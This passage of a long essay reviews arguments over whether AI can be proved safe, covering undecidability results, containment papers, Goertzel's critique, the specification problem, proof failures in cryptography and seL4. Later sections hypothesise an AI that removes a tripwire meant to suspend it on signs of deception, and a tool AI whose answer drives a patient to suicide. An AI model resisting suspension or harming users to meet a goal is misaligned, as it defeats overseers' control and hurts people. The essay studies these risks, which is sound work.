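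This is a complete answer to Rice's theorem, though it leaves the designers to find such a design. It doesn't help anyone who has produced an AI they don't understand and wants to verify it afterwards. The opening post of *design implement and verify* drew this conclusion. It argued that there was no point in trying to verify "an arbitrarily complex, opaque blob" after the fact and that people had to develop the design and its verification together, not that Friendly AI was impossible. The critic objected that even a big neural network is not an arbitrary program, because it has a lot of structure that a verifier can use. This is correct as far as Rice's theorem is concerned. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops, so the obstacle to verifying one pass through it is the amount of computation required, not undecidability.

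### A checker that may reject safe programs

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe, but not one that errs only by rejecting some safe programs. Suppose that every program must be submitted with a formal proof that it is safe, and that a checker only goes through the proof line by line. The checker always finishes, because the proof is finite, and it never accepts an unsafe program, provided that its axioms are true.

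Let the requirement for a greenhouse controller be that it never sets the thermostat below 5 degrees. The checker receives three programs:

- Program A always chooses 15 degrees. The proof takes a few lines, and the checker accepts it.
- Program B always chooses −5 degrees. It has no valid proof of safety, so the checker rejects it.
- Program C chooses 15 degrees but also searches for an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. If it ever finds one, it switches to −5 degrees. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that there isn't one, so nobody can supply the proof, and the checker rejects C even though C may be perfectly safe.

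Better mathematicians might one day prove C safe, but no single theory can prove every safe program safe. If one did, a procedure could search for a proof that a program is safe while also running it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer. Eventually the search would find a proof if the program were safe, or a run would do the forbidden thing if it were not. The procedure would decide safety for every program, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

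When designers can't prove a program safe, they can often change it so that they can. If they add a last step to C that replaces any setting below 5 degrees with 5, the new version has a short safety proof, whether or not odd perfect numbers exist. If C was already safe, the new version behaves exactly as C did. This works because a simple comparison can identify a forbidden setting. Nobody has such a test for unfriendly actions, and a solution to the halting problem would not provide one.

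Similarly, an AI that rewrites itself only after proving the change is safe will reject some safe changes, in addition to those that Löb's theorem blocks. But it won't accept a harmful change if its axioms are true.

### Legg's theorem about powerful predictors

A checker that accepts only proved programs is useless for building an AI if no capable program has a proof. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) contains a theorem that seems to suggest that none does. The theorem is about predictors, which are programs that read a string of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Its time and memory are unlimited. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes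 the same guesses.

The derivation has three steps:

1. Every predictor fails on some sequence. To construct one, run the predictor, write down the opposite of its guess as the next digit, and repeat. The predictor is then wrong every time. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
2. A powerful predictor has to be complex. Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. The sequence constructed to defeat it must then have a complexity greater than *n*. Since that sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, the predictor's own complexity must be at least about *n*.
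3. For large *n*, no proof can identify such a predictor. Suppose that a formal theory proved, about some particular program, that it learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. A search program could then go through all the proofs in the theory, one after another, and output the first program with a proof of this kind. The search program is short, because it contains only the rules of the theory, some fixed code and the number *n*. It is also a complete description of the predictor it finds, so that predictor has a low complexity. But the second step requires a complexity of at least about *n*, so there can't be any such proof.

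For example, suppose *n* is one million. Writing down this number takes about 30 bits in the encoding Legg uses. If the rest of the search program takes 1,000 bits, the whole program would be a description, about 1,030 bits long, of a predictor whose shortest description is about a million bits long. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of theory and computer, proofs are no longer possible once *n* reaches somewhere around 1,000, the length in bits of a 125-byte program.

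Predictors above this limit do exist, and Legg describes one for each *n*. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and bases its guess on one that agrees with the digits so far. Some of those programs will get stuck and never produce another digit. To avoid waiting for them, the predictor has to contain the number of programs that go on producing digits forever. This number always exists, but no general procedure can calculate it, so people could have the right predictor without being able to show that it was right.

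Legg extended the result to agents that learn from rewards. They have to predict which actions will bring rewards, so he concluded that mathematics can't be used to discover extremely powerful agents of this kind either. He expected the development of very general prediction algorithms to become mainly experimental.

To count as "powerful" here, however, a predictor has to learn every sequence that a short program can generate, including those that take extremely long to compute. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose generating program reaches the *n*th digit in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all *n* past some point. For the 100th digit, the limit is about 10^30 steps, far beyond any real computer. So there is a proof for a predictor that learns everything anyone could ever compute, and the unprovable part of more powerful predictors' abilities concerns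 sequences that nobody will encounter. The short predictor is much too slow to use, though. Legg acknowledged that it would be more reasonable to limit the resources of both the sequences and the predictors, and to ask how quickly a predictor learns, but he expected that problem to be much harder to analyze.

The theorem also doesn't apply to safety, since the statement it shows to be unprovable is about power. The greenhouse controller could use any predictor, however powerful, to choose its settings, and the last step would still keep the thermostat at 5 degrees or above. The proof of this would not depend on how good the predictor was.

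A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful. This seems to have been the central idea of Legg's blog post from the same year, "Unprovability of Friendly AI", which sketched an argument directly against Yudkowsky's goal. The sketch did not hold up, but the idea would still be a difficulty for anyone who wanted to prove that an AI will bring about good results, because doing so takes ability. Yudkowsky avoided this difficulty by asking only for a proof of what the AI is trying to do.

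### Computers with a finite memory

Turing's proof assumes a machine that can always use more memory, and no real computer can. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, raised this point on the SL4 mailing list, summarizing a published theorem about realistic computers. A computer with finite memory has a finite number *N* of possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, each state determines the next. Within *N* + 1 steps, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle by running it for that many steps.

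The reply is correct, but *N* is far too large for it to help. Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at about 10^80). For one gigabyte, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits.

The paper that Powell summarized conceded that the method was only theoretical. Powell disagreed. He suggested breaking a program into functions that each need a few megabytes of memory, and thought that a few terabytes of storage would be enough to list all the states of one function. He said a machine mind could check all its own code this way as its first action. But he had calculated the number of states by squaring the number of bits instead of raising 2 to that power. For one megabyte, squaring gives about 70 trillion states, which would fit on a few large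 disks. The true number has about 2.5 million digits. Breaking a program into parts is still good advice, but only because it shortens proofs, as an engineer's lemmas do.

A self-improving AI might also buy or build more memory, so its designers can't simply use today's *N* in the argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds to Rice's and Gödel's theorems one about finite systems, by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. So if there is no limit on how large an AI and its surroundings may be, knowing that they are finite doesn't make every question about them decidable. But this theorem, too, is about deciding every statement, and it doesn't rule out proofs of particular ones, such as the proof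 that the sorting routine works for every finite list.

### Containment and arbitrary programs

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting argument to the containment of a superintelligence, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Many press reports presented their paper as a refutation of the whole idea of designing complex AI safely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains why it is not. The paper's core is the two-step program above, which simulates another program and then takes a harmful action. CSER points out that no procedure can settle every mathematical question either, yet people can still prove individual theorems such as Pythagoras's.

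Alfonseca and colleagues knew that a theorem about all programs need not apply to a particular program, so they also assumed that a superintelligence would be general enough to run any program as part of its own operation. Guaranteeing its safety would then require guaranteeing the safety of every program it might run.

CSER replied that engineers could in principle build the AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary, and a sensible AI would choose routines that are likely to finish and to be useful. CSER also argued that humans can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but this doesn't make them unpredictable in principle.

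The assumption is also doubtful because running an arbitrary program is dangerous only if its results can lead to arbitrary actions. The greenhouse controller can run the search for odd perfect numbers, or any other program, as long as the last step comes between the result and the thermostat and the program can't remove it. But for an AI with wide powers to act in the world, that last step would have to recognize harm in general, and nobody knows how to write it. CSER argued only that mathematics does not make the consequences of running an AI unpredictable, and it expected that they might still be very hard to predict in practice.

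In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024), a physicist at the University of Colorado, questioned whether Rice's theorem applies even to the general problem. He constructed a formal theory of the traits people want in machines, such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and asked when it is logically possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has one. Contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, he found that Rice's theorem can't settle this in general. One reason for caution is that the theorem covers only properties of a program's input and output, and a trait may also depend on how the program is built. For example, a checker can always tell whether a program ends with one specified line of code.

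Other researchers accept the undecidability result and draw much the same lesson as Yudkowsky. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard for its outputs. They conclude that an AI's architecture should guarantee alignment from the start, rather than leaving it to be added to an arbitrary model afterwards. They also want the architecture to guarantee that the AI reaches a final state after a finite number of steps.

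Such a guarantee would be useful because people could find out what the AI does with any one input by waiting, but it would not make safety decidable. The perverse adding program always stops, after running T for at most *a* steps, and there is still no general way to tell whether it adds correctly for every input. An AI that always stops could also do great harm before stopping.

### What "impossible" would have to mean

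Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest claims of impossibility. In a paper on the unpredictability of AI, he lists Rice's theorem among the results that limit software verification. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he goes further and concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI. In his view, they can hope at best for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and safer AI is not enough when human survival is at stake.

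Yampolskiy's paper has an epigraph that he attributes to "young Eliezer Yudkowsky," which reads, "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!" Yudkowsky later came to distrust such statements. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Yudkowsky compared them to past claims that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine, get useful energy from nuclear reactions or fly to the Moon. A claim that something is impossible covers every approach that anyone has tried or will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. The claim that Friendly AI is impossible even in theory would have to cover every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are kind and wish they were kinder. Yudkowsky granted that there were plausible reasons the problem might be beyond human ability, but he thought it more likely that it had a solution which nobody would get around to finding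 in time.

Yudkowsky also distinguished two uses of "impossible". It may mean that somebody has derived a contradiction from stated axioms, or only that the speaker can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy accepts the distinction and aims for the first kind of impossibility. But he analyzes what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easy cases for later work. If people could control the worst case, they could presumably control the easier ones too, but showing that the worst case is hopeless wouldn't show that every design for a self-improving AI is. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and that work on an AI's motivation shouldn't wait until after deployment.

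His standard of 100% safety is also higher than Yudkowsky's, which allowed for faulty transistors and unproved axioms. To refute Yudkowsky's standard, an argument would have to show that the remaining risk can't be made small, not just that certainty is unattainable.

Yampolskiy's point about the burden of proof is stronger. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't known to be unsolvable before they invest in it, and that nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved. The same is true of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's answers show that the theorems aren't reasons to give up, but they don't supply a design that anyone understands well enough to prove Friendly.

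## The objection that real minds and human values cannot be formalised

Other critics accept that engineers can prove things about a system designed to make proofs possible. They doubt that a system with general intelligence could be designed that way, or that people can state human values precisely enough to use them in a proof.

### Loosemore's complex systems

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, began arguing on SL4 in September 2005, in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, that Yudkowsky had overlooked that a mind is a complex system. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he described a complex system as many similar and fairly simple elements that exchange messages and adapt. The rules for each element may be short and exact, but nobody can work out from them what the whole system will do without running it.

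Loosemore thought that the mind was probably a system of this kind. His evidence was that nobody had yet derived a mind's behavior from the workings of its parts. He did not claim to prove it, because his own theory implied that nobody could. He therefore considered "proof" the wrong word for any claim about how an AGI would behave. He compared demanding such a proof to demanding a proof that no tree could ever naturally evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Biologists are confident that no such tree will ever exist, but they haven't derived this from the laws of genetics.

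In another message, Loosemore likened Yudkowsky to the astronomers who followed Ptolemy. They could match any observed motion of a planet by adding more circles to its path, so they saw no reason to look for the real mechanism.

Complex behavior doesn't rule out every proof, however. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live or dead cells, and each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbors. No general method can predict the fate of every pattern, but a two-line proof from these local rules establishes a fact about the whole system. A dead cell with no live neighbors always stays dead, so no pattern can spread by more than one cell per step. After 100 steps, any cell more than 100 cells away from the original pattern is still dead.

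Goal stability could be provable, like this speed limit, or unpredictable, like the fate of a pattern, depending on how the AI is built. If every rewrite has to pass one check against one stored goal, a theorem can describe both. If the AI's motives arise from the interaction of thousands of parts, a theorem may have nothing definite to describe.

Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, answered that AGIs open to formal verification "will resemble software systems more than organic systems". He thought they would also make better use of existing computers, which engineers design to run software, not to simulate organisms. When Loosemore protested that he had said no such thing, Wilson replied that his assertion implied it.

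Wilson's reply is logically sound, since a theorem about organic minds does not apply to other minds. But it assumes that a non-organic mind is possible, and the only general intelligence anyone had seen at the time was organic.

Loosemore wanted to create a development environment that let researchers quickly build many different systems and see how changing the local mechanisms affected the whole. They would give small artificial minds different motivations, let them interact in simple virtual worlds, and watch how they cooperated and reacted to threats, and whether they broke down. Wilson thought such experiments were reasonable in themselves but "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic" as a way to design a Friendly AI. He believed anyone who tried to find stable motivations by trial and error would probably get everyone killed.

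Loosemore's own proposal weakens his objection. He wanted the motivational system to be separate from the rest of the mind, as he believed it was in human beings. A theorem could describe such a system even if nobody could predict the mind's thoughts.

### A provable core in a messy mind

Ben Goertzel, later the best-known critic of the demand for proof, favored formal verification in 2005. The day after Loosemore's first message, Goertzel's *Formal Verification of Functional Programs* (2005) described tools for proving chosen properties of Haskell programs. One of them, Programatica, let a programmer support a claim about a program by simply asserting it, running automatic tests, or giving a formal proof. Other work made it possible to prove that two modules sharing the same memory could never interact.

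Goertzel called this general approach a prerequisite to safe AGI. Without it, nobody could be sure that a bug hadn't prevented a supposedly Friendly architecture from being Friendly. A proof that the planning module can't overwrite the module that stores the goal would meet his requirement, which is much less demanding than a theorem about every later version of an AI. Such a proof would be useful even if the mind's behavior as a whole were unpredictable.

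By 2013 the Institute, now MIRI, was also considering partial proofs. In a note to its post on mathematical proof, MIRI wrote that it did not expect to verify an entire AGI, and that perhaps only the top control layer of an early one would have a design that allowed formal proofs.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky telling two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, which parts of an AI need rigor. He said that parts that only supply beliefs or suggestions can be fairly messy, but parts that set policy or change the AI's code need rigor because an error there can permanently alter what the AI is trying to do. Amodei asked about a visual system that Google might one day train by statistical methods. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one into a Friendly AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and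 the system made no policy decisions. He was much more pessimistic about adding a Friendly architecture to a complete AI that somebody had built without regard to safety.

This division answers a good part of Loosemore's objection, because most of the mind can be as complex as it needs to be. But the goal is about people, and the AI would have to rely on its learned parts to recognize them. If its visual system mistakes shop-window dummies for people, an AI with a provably unchanged goal of protecting people will protect dummies. Amodei thought that such an AI could come to understand the limitations of its visual system. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, which the AI can discover by looking again, but less plausible for the question of what should count as a person, because looking again won't answer it.

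Luke Muehlhauser compared the whole task to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts, prove certain properties of others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause faults. Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover's designers know it will work in an extremely restricted environment. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would need much more work.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, though he directed nothing there except OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Institute had helped to fund. In October 2010 he wrote his essay on the Institute's "Scary Idea", which IEET, the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also carried. Commenters on his blog had been telling him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everybody. He could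 not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from the Institute's writings and from conversations:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to human beings.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon develop into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
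4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is very likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found only the first premise reasonably plausible, and he wasn't convinced of that one. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some AGI had very obviously shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on the fourth premise and said the probability would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to identify.

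Goertzel's version of the second premise is not quite what the Institute's supporters believed. One of them objected that the main danger was programmers underestimating how hard it is to give an AI even roughly human values in the first place, rather than those values drifting later. Goertzel's point about history doesn't answer this objection, because people who disagree about values still share a great deal that an AI would have to acquire.

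Goertzel's criticism of the fourth premise is stronger. The Institute claimed that catastrophe was highly likely without a proof, and he was right that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely. But he gave no estimate of his own. Somebody who thought the risk was one in ten could still want a proof if waiting for it did little harm. Goertzel thought waiting would do a lot of harm, because people were dying every day of diseases that an AGI might cure, and because other dangerous technologies were advancing anyway. He was more worried about malicious people using an early AGI than about a takeoff.

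He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. Applying a theorem about a mathematical computer to a real one depends on a theory of physics, and physicists revise their theories. A proof also could not rule out an alien race that is waiting to eat humanity once it becomes clever enough. Neither point weakens Yudkowsky's plan much. Chips that engineers verified under one theory of physics keep working when physicists adopt a better one, at least until an AI starts building new kinds of hardware. Such aliens would affect what happens to humanity, but not what the AI is trying to do.

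Goertzel's more serious doubt was that a general intelligence with a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He said that neuroscience and his own design work both pointed this way. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. Unpredictable actions alone wouldn't matter, as the example of Deep Blue shows. Goertzel would need to show that the goals must be unpredictable too. He strongly suspected this, but he gave no argument for it in the essay.

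He preferred to start with artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study the ethics and intelligence of these early AGIs and work towards a theory of both. Humanity would then know far more when deciding whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies.

Goertzel wanted a theory that would let people extrapolate from tests of AIs, as engineers do with beams, rather than simply trust the AIs that pass. The theory would still have to hold for minds much more powerful than any that researchers had studied, and in circumstances those minds had never been in.

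### Stating what people want

Even a perfect proof needs a formula for the goal, and the difficulty of writing one that means what people want it to mean is usually called the specification problem. Bill Hibbard raised it with Yudkowsky in May 2003, before Yudkowsky had asked for any proof. In his *SIAI critique*, Hibbard examined the terms that the Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI depended on. An AI was to acquire "valid" and "good" goals, follow the "programmers' intentions" and correct whatever was "mistaken", but he found no rigorous standard for any of these terms, even in the longer documents behind the guidelines. He suspected that no such standard could be set without further values, because values can only be derived from other values.

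In December 2005, after reading about coherent extrapolated volition, Hibbard wrote in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the newer theory had removed this ambiguity. That seems generous, because the theory still describes in English what people would want if they "knew more" and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky himself had admitted in January that the link between a programmer's intention and a formula was weak and unverifiable.

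Hibbard's new objections were more specific. He argued that any forecast of what people would want is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, so there may be no single volition for the AI to carry out. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky mocked proposals to recognize human happiness but expected his own system to recognize human screams. Yudkowsky had pictured such proposals ending in a universe full of tiny smiley faces, yet he did not explain how his system would succeed at recognition where others failed. This complaint is fair, because an AI that extrapolates human wishes must first identify the humans, and a formula for "human" can go wrong just as a formula for "smile" can.

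Hibbard was less convincing about Gödel. He argued that an AI subject to a formal proof must be based on a consistent mathematical system, and then relied on the physicist Roger Penrose's claim that any machine of this kind is less capable than a human being. Most logicians reject Penrose's argument, partly because it assumes that people can see that their own reasoning is consistent. In any case, a proof about a program doesn't limit the program to beliefs it can prove. An AI could guess, experiment and estimate probabilities, as long as it required strict proof before rewriting itself.

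Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, name the specification problem as one of three obstacles to proving an AI Friendly that might be insurmountable. The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need a formal definition of Friendliness, although moral philosophers had failed for centuries to formalize morality. If it depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of those, and physics still had no complete and consistent theory.

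An example in their paper shows how much depends on the definition. Bob Jones often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be nonviolent. Coherent extrapolated volition leaves out the desire because Bob aspires to be rid of it. Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, uses a compact and consistent set of values close to those people actually hold, and leaves out the desire because hardly anyone shares it. If most people hated Martians and wished they didn't, extrapolation would probably still leave out the hatred, but aggregation might include it. An AI could provably keep either definition forever, but the proof would not help anyone choose between them.

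Goertzel and Pitt concluded that people could not guarantee Friendliness but could improve the odds. Their nine suggestions include teaching an AGI ethics through interaction as it develops, keeping early self-improvement slow and closely involving humans in it, and giving the AGI a stable, hierarchical goal system. This goal system is close to what Yudkowsky wanted, though without a mathematical proof.

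### Technical and philosophical failure

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, like that of the smiley-face AI, from philosophical failure, in which the makers choose the wrong goal, so that nobody benefits even if the AI works as they intended. His example was communism. Many of its early supporters were idealists who did not have the Soviet Union's example to learn from. If they had programmed an AI to establish communism, they would have given it a means as its goal instead of the end they cared about. Even if the AI had learned that communism made people miserable, it would have had no reason to stop.

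A proof of goal stability protects against only one of the errors in this table:

| What goes wrong | Kind of failure | Would the proof prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rewrite accidentally changes the goal | Technical | Yes, if its axioms are true |
| The formula picks out smiley faces instead of happy people | Technical | No |
| The AI has a false picture of the world and harms people while trying to help | Technical | No |
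| The formula captures exactly what the makers wanted, and they wanted the wrong thing | Philosophical | No |

In the second and fourth cases, the proof could make matters worse. An AI whose goals drift might drift away from a harmful goal, though there is no reason to expect it to drift towards anything good.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition partly to deal with philosophical failure. The AI's developers would give it a procedure for working out what people want, rather than their own conclusions about the best society. This lowers the risk that one generation's political mistakes become permanent, but choosing the procedure is itself a philosophical decision. MIRI later acknowledged that specifying friendliness seemed much harder than specifying security or safety because it takes "a heavy dose of philosophy", which people are notoriously bad at.

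### How proofs of security have failed

MIRI made this concession in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which uses cryptography to show how a "provably secure" system can be insecure. Michael Rabin's encryption system, for example, is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved.

Rabin's theorem also failed to describe everything an attacker can do. In his system, the public key is a number *n* that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but 77, which is 7 × 11, is large enough to show the attack that the cryptographer Ron Rivest soon pointed out:

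1. The attacker picks a number, say 10, and squares it. Dividing 100 by 77 leaves 23.
2. She tricks the owner of the key into decrypting 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the owner can't tell which one she started from.
3. Suppose he returns 45. She subtracts 10 and gets 35. The largest factor that 35 shares with 77 is 7, so she has found one of the secret primes and can read every message.

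An answer of 32 would also give her a prime, while 10 or 67 would not help her, so each attempt has an even chance of success. Rabin's theorem is still true, and the attack uses the same reasoning as his proof, which shows that anyone able to decrypt messages can factor *n*. Rabin took this to mean that attackers would be unable to decrypt, but here the owner of the key decrypts for them.

Later attackers found other gaps. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Others have used the power a computer consumes or the radiation it gives off while encrypting, neither of which appears in the usual mathematical model.

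MIRI's last example is a faulty proof. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature, OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that OMS was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

A proof checker would very probably have caught the OMS error, and Yudkowsky always had machine-checked proofs in mind. Rabin's unproved assumption is also riskier than assuming that arithmetic is consistent. The incomplete specification is the most worrying case for Friendly AI, because no checker can detect an attack, or a way of satisfying a goal, that the specification doesn't mention.

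Gwern found some comfort in the history of mathematics, where flawed proofs are common but the theorems usually turn out to be true anyway. The mathematician Ralph Boas reportedly said, after editing a journal of reviews, that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them.

It is doubtful that anyone has such a sense about Friendly AI. Wei Dai suggested two reasons why proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often than proofs of security. People can test an algorithm and discard a false conjecture before trying to prove it, and a correct algorithm is easier to define than a secure cipher. He thought Friendliness was even harder to test and to define than security. Cryptographers had also had decades to learn from broken systems.

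### A bet without feedback

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, quoted Dai's worry about faulty proofs in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and thought it understated the danger. He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that the superintelligence's goals were Friendly. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, and the Institute believed it was airtight, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

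His reasons match the rows of the table: the formula might not express the programmers' values, those values might be catastrophic in an unforeseen way, or the AI might have a false model of the world that caused no trouble until it had greatly changed its surroundings. He also relied on a general intuition that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

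Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky might be thinking of a caricature in which the programmers prove something irrelevant and then feel safe. He wrote that safety comes mostly from "proving the right thing" and that most goals that look plausible at first would kill everyone even if they were provably stable. But he argued that human wishes and the traps are only finitely complicated, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance, with 90% confidence, that a hundred careful experts would miss a trap.

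Yudkowsky's answer doesn't give a low figure for the number of traps, and even a finite number can be too many. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. His main point was that in Karnofsky's scenario the first wrong guess might be the last.

Karnofsky preferred to avoid the problem by building a "tool" instead of an agent. Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. A general AI could do the same for any kind of plan. It would have no goals about the world that could go wrong, and people could use it to study Friendliness and to test goals before giving them to an agent.

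Yudkowsky doubted that Karnofsky's tool would remove the specification problem, because somebody would still have to define what it means to inform the user well. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI chooses answers by how accurate and effective they turn out to be. It might reply that he will certainly die soon. If he then kills himself, the prediction was correct and the disease is gone at no cost. Requiring plans to be understandable is also difficult, since the full reason for one of Deep Blue's moves is a tree of billions of possible continuations. But the patient example concerns a program that selects answers by their effects on the user, which Google Maps does not do. Karnofsky's tool is safer as long as its makers can keep the calculation of plans separate from that kind of selection.

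### If a less careful AGI comes first

The Institute's plan could also fail because it took too long. Kaj Sotala and a co-author argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) that a team free to use imperfect rules of thumb would reach AGI before a team that first had to complete a theory. They expected the winner to resemble OpenCog, a big, messy system with drives that might combine in unforeseen ways. OpenCog did not win, but they were right that teams working without a complete theory would move faster. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks that companies trained on huge amounts of data, not systems derived from a theory of Friendliness.

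Critics also pointed out that the Institute's own AI would not match its theory exactly, because a working program would need compromises that the proof did not cover. The proof might also be wrong. Even a "provably Friendly" AI would therefore need the same kinds of safeguards as a messy one.

They therefore wanted some effort to go into imperfect safety measures. They compared a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving a method that works 40% of the time, which gives a 16% chance of safety overall. Yudkowsky disputed the method's 40% success rate, replying that a design which seems 40% likely to work will almost certainly fail over a billion rewrites. With the other figures unchanged, the imperfect method is the better choice as long as its real chance of working is above 25%. If small risks do recur with every rewrite, that chance is close to zero and the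 argument for imperfect methods fails.

MIRI summed up its position in a post, saying that a Friendly AI "might work" if its makers prove it correct and "definitely won't work" if they don't. The first claim is modest, since it offers no guarantee and allows for every failure in the table. The second is as strong as the claim that Goertzel attacked, and MIRI doesn't argue for it in the post.

Cryptography, which the post uses for its examples, suggests that "definitely won't work" is too strong a claim about unproved designs. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's data, has no proof of security, not even a conditional one like Rabin's. People trust it because experts have attacked it in public for more than two decades without success. This doesn't show that an unproved AI could be safe, since the experts could try as many attacks as they liked and people would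 have survived a failure. But the post's claim holds only if the compounding argument applies to every unproved design, including one that makes few rewrites or whose risks fall quickly.

A cryptography researcher in the discussion of Sotala's post thought the critics were attacking a position nobody held, since no professional cryptographer promises perfect safety. He also recalled a theorem that was published in a major peer-reviewed journal but turned out to be false. A student found the counterexample while trying to implement the theorem for his thesis.

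When somebody asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong, one commenter recommended several layers of security, so that an error in one need not be fatal. Yudkowsky accepted two kinds of backup: a tripwire that suspends the AI if it starts looking for ways to deceive its makers, and people watching for warning signs that nobody knows how to put into code. He thought these were useful only if the makers abandoned the whole approach once an alarm went off, and that correcting the visible fault and carrying on would be suicide.

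A tripwire also has to survive the AI's rewrites of itself. The AI will keep it only if, under its goals, being suspended and examined when the tripwire is triggered is better than carrying on with its plans. Yudkowsky called this a hard open problem. It is again a problem of goal stability, because the designers would need to know that this stays true of every later version.

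## How much has been proved about real systems

When Yudkowsky asked for a proof that would cover every later version of an AI, the best evidence that anything similar was possible came from chip design. Engineers have since proved whole programs correct, and researchers can prove some facts about trained neural networks. But these systems don't rewrite themselves, and the proofs are not about goals.

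### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In 2009 a group in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that the code of a kernel called seL4 only ever does what its specification allows, a property called functional correctness. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote in *seL4* that they believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

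The team described the kernel at three levels and proved that each lower level does only what the level above allows. For example, the most abstract description lets the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, pick any program that is ready. The second, which the team generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, fixes the data structures and the order of the search. The third is the C code, which the team wrote by hand to make it fast. A large class of properties proved for the abstract description therefore also holds for the C code.

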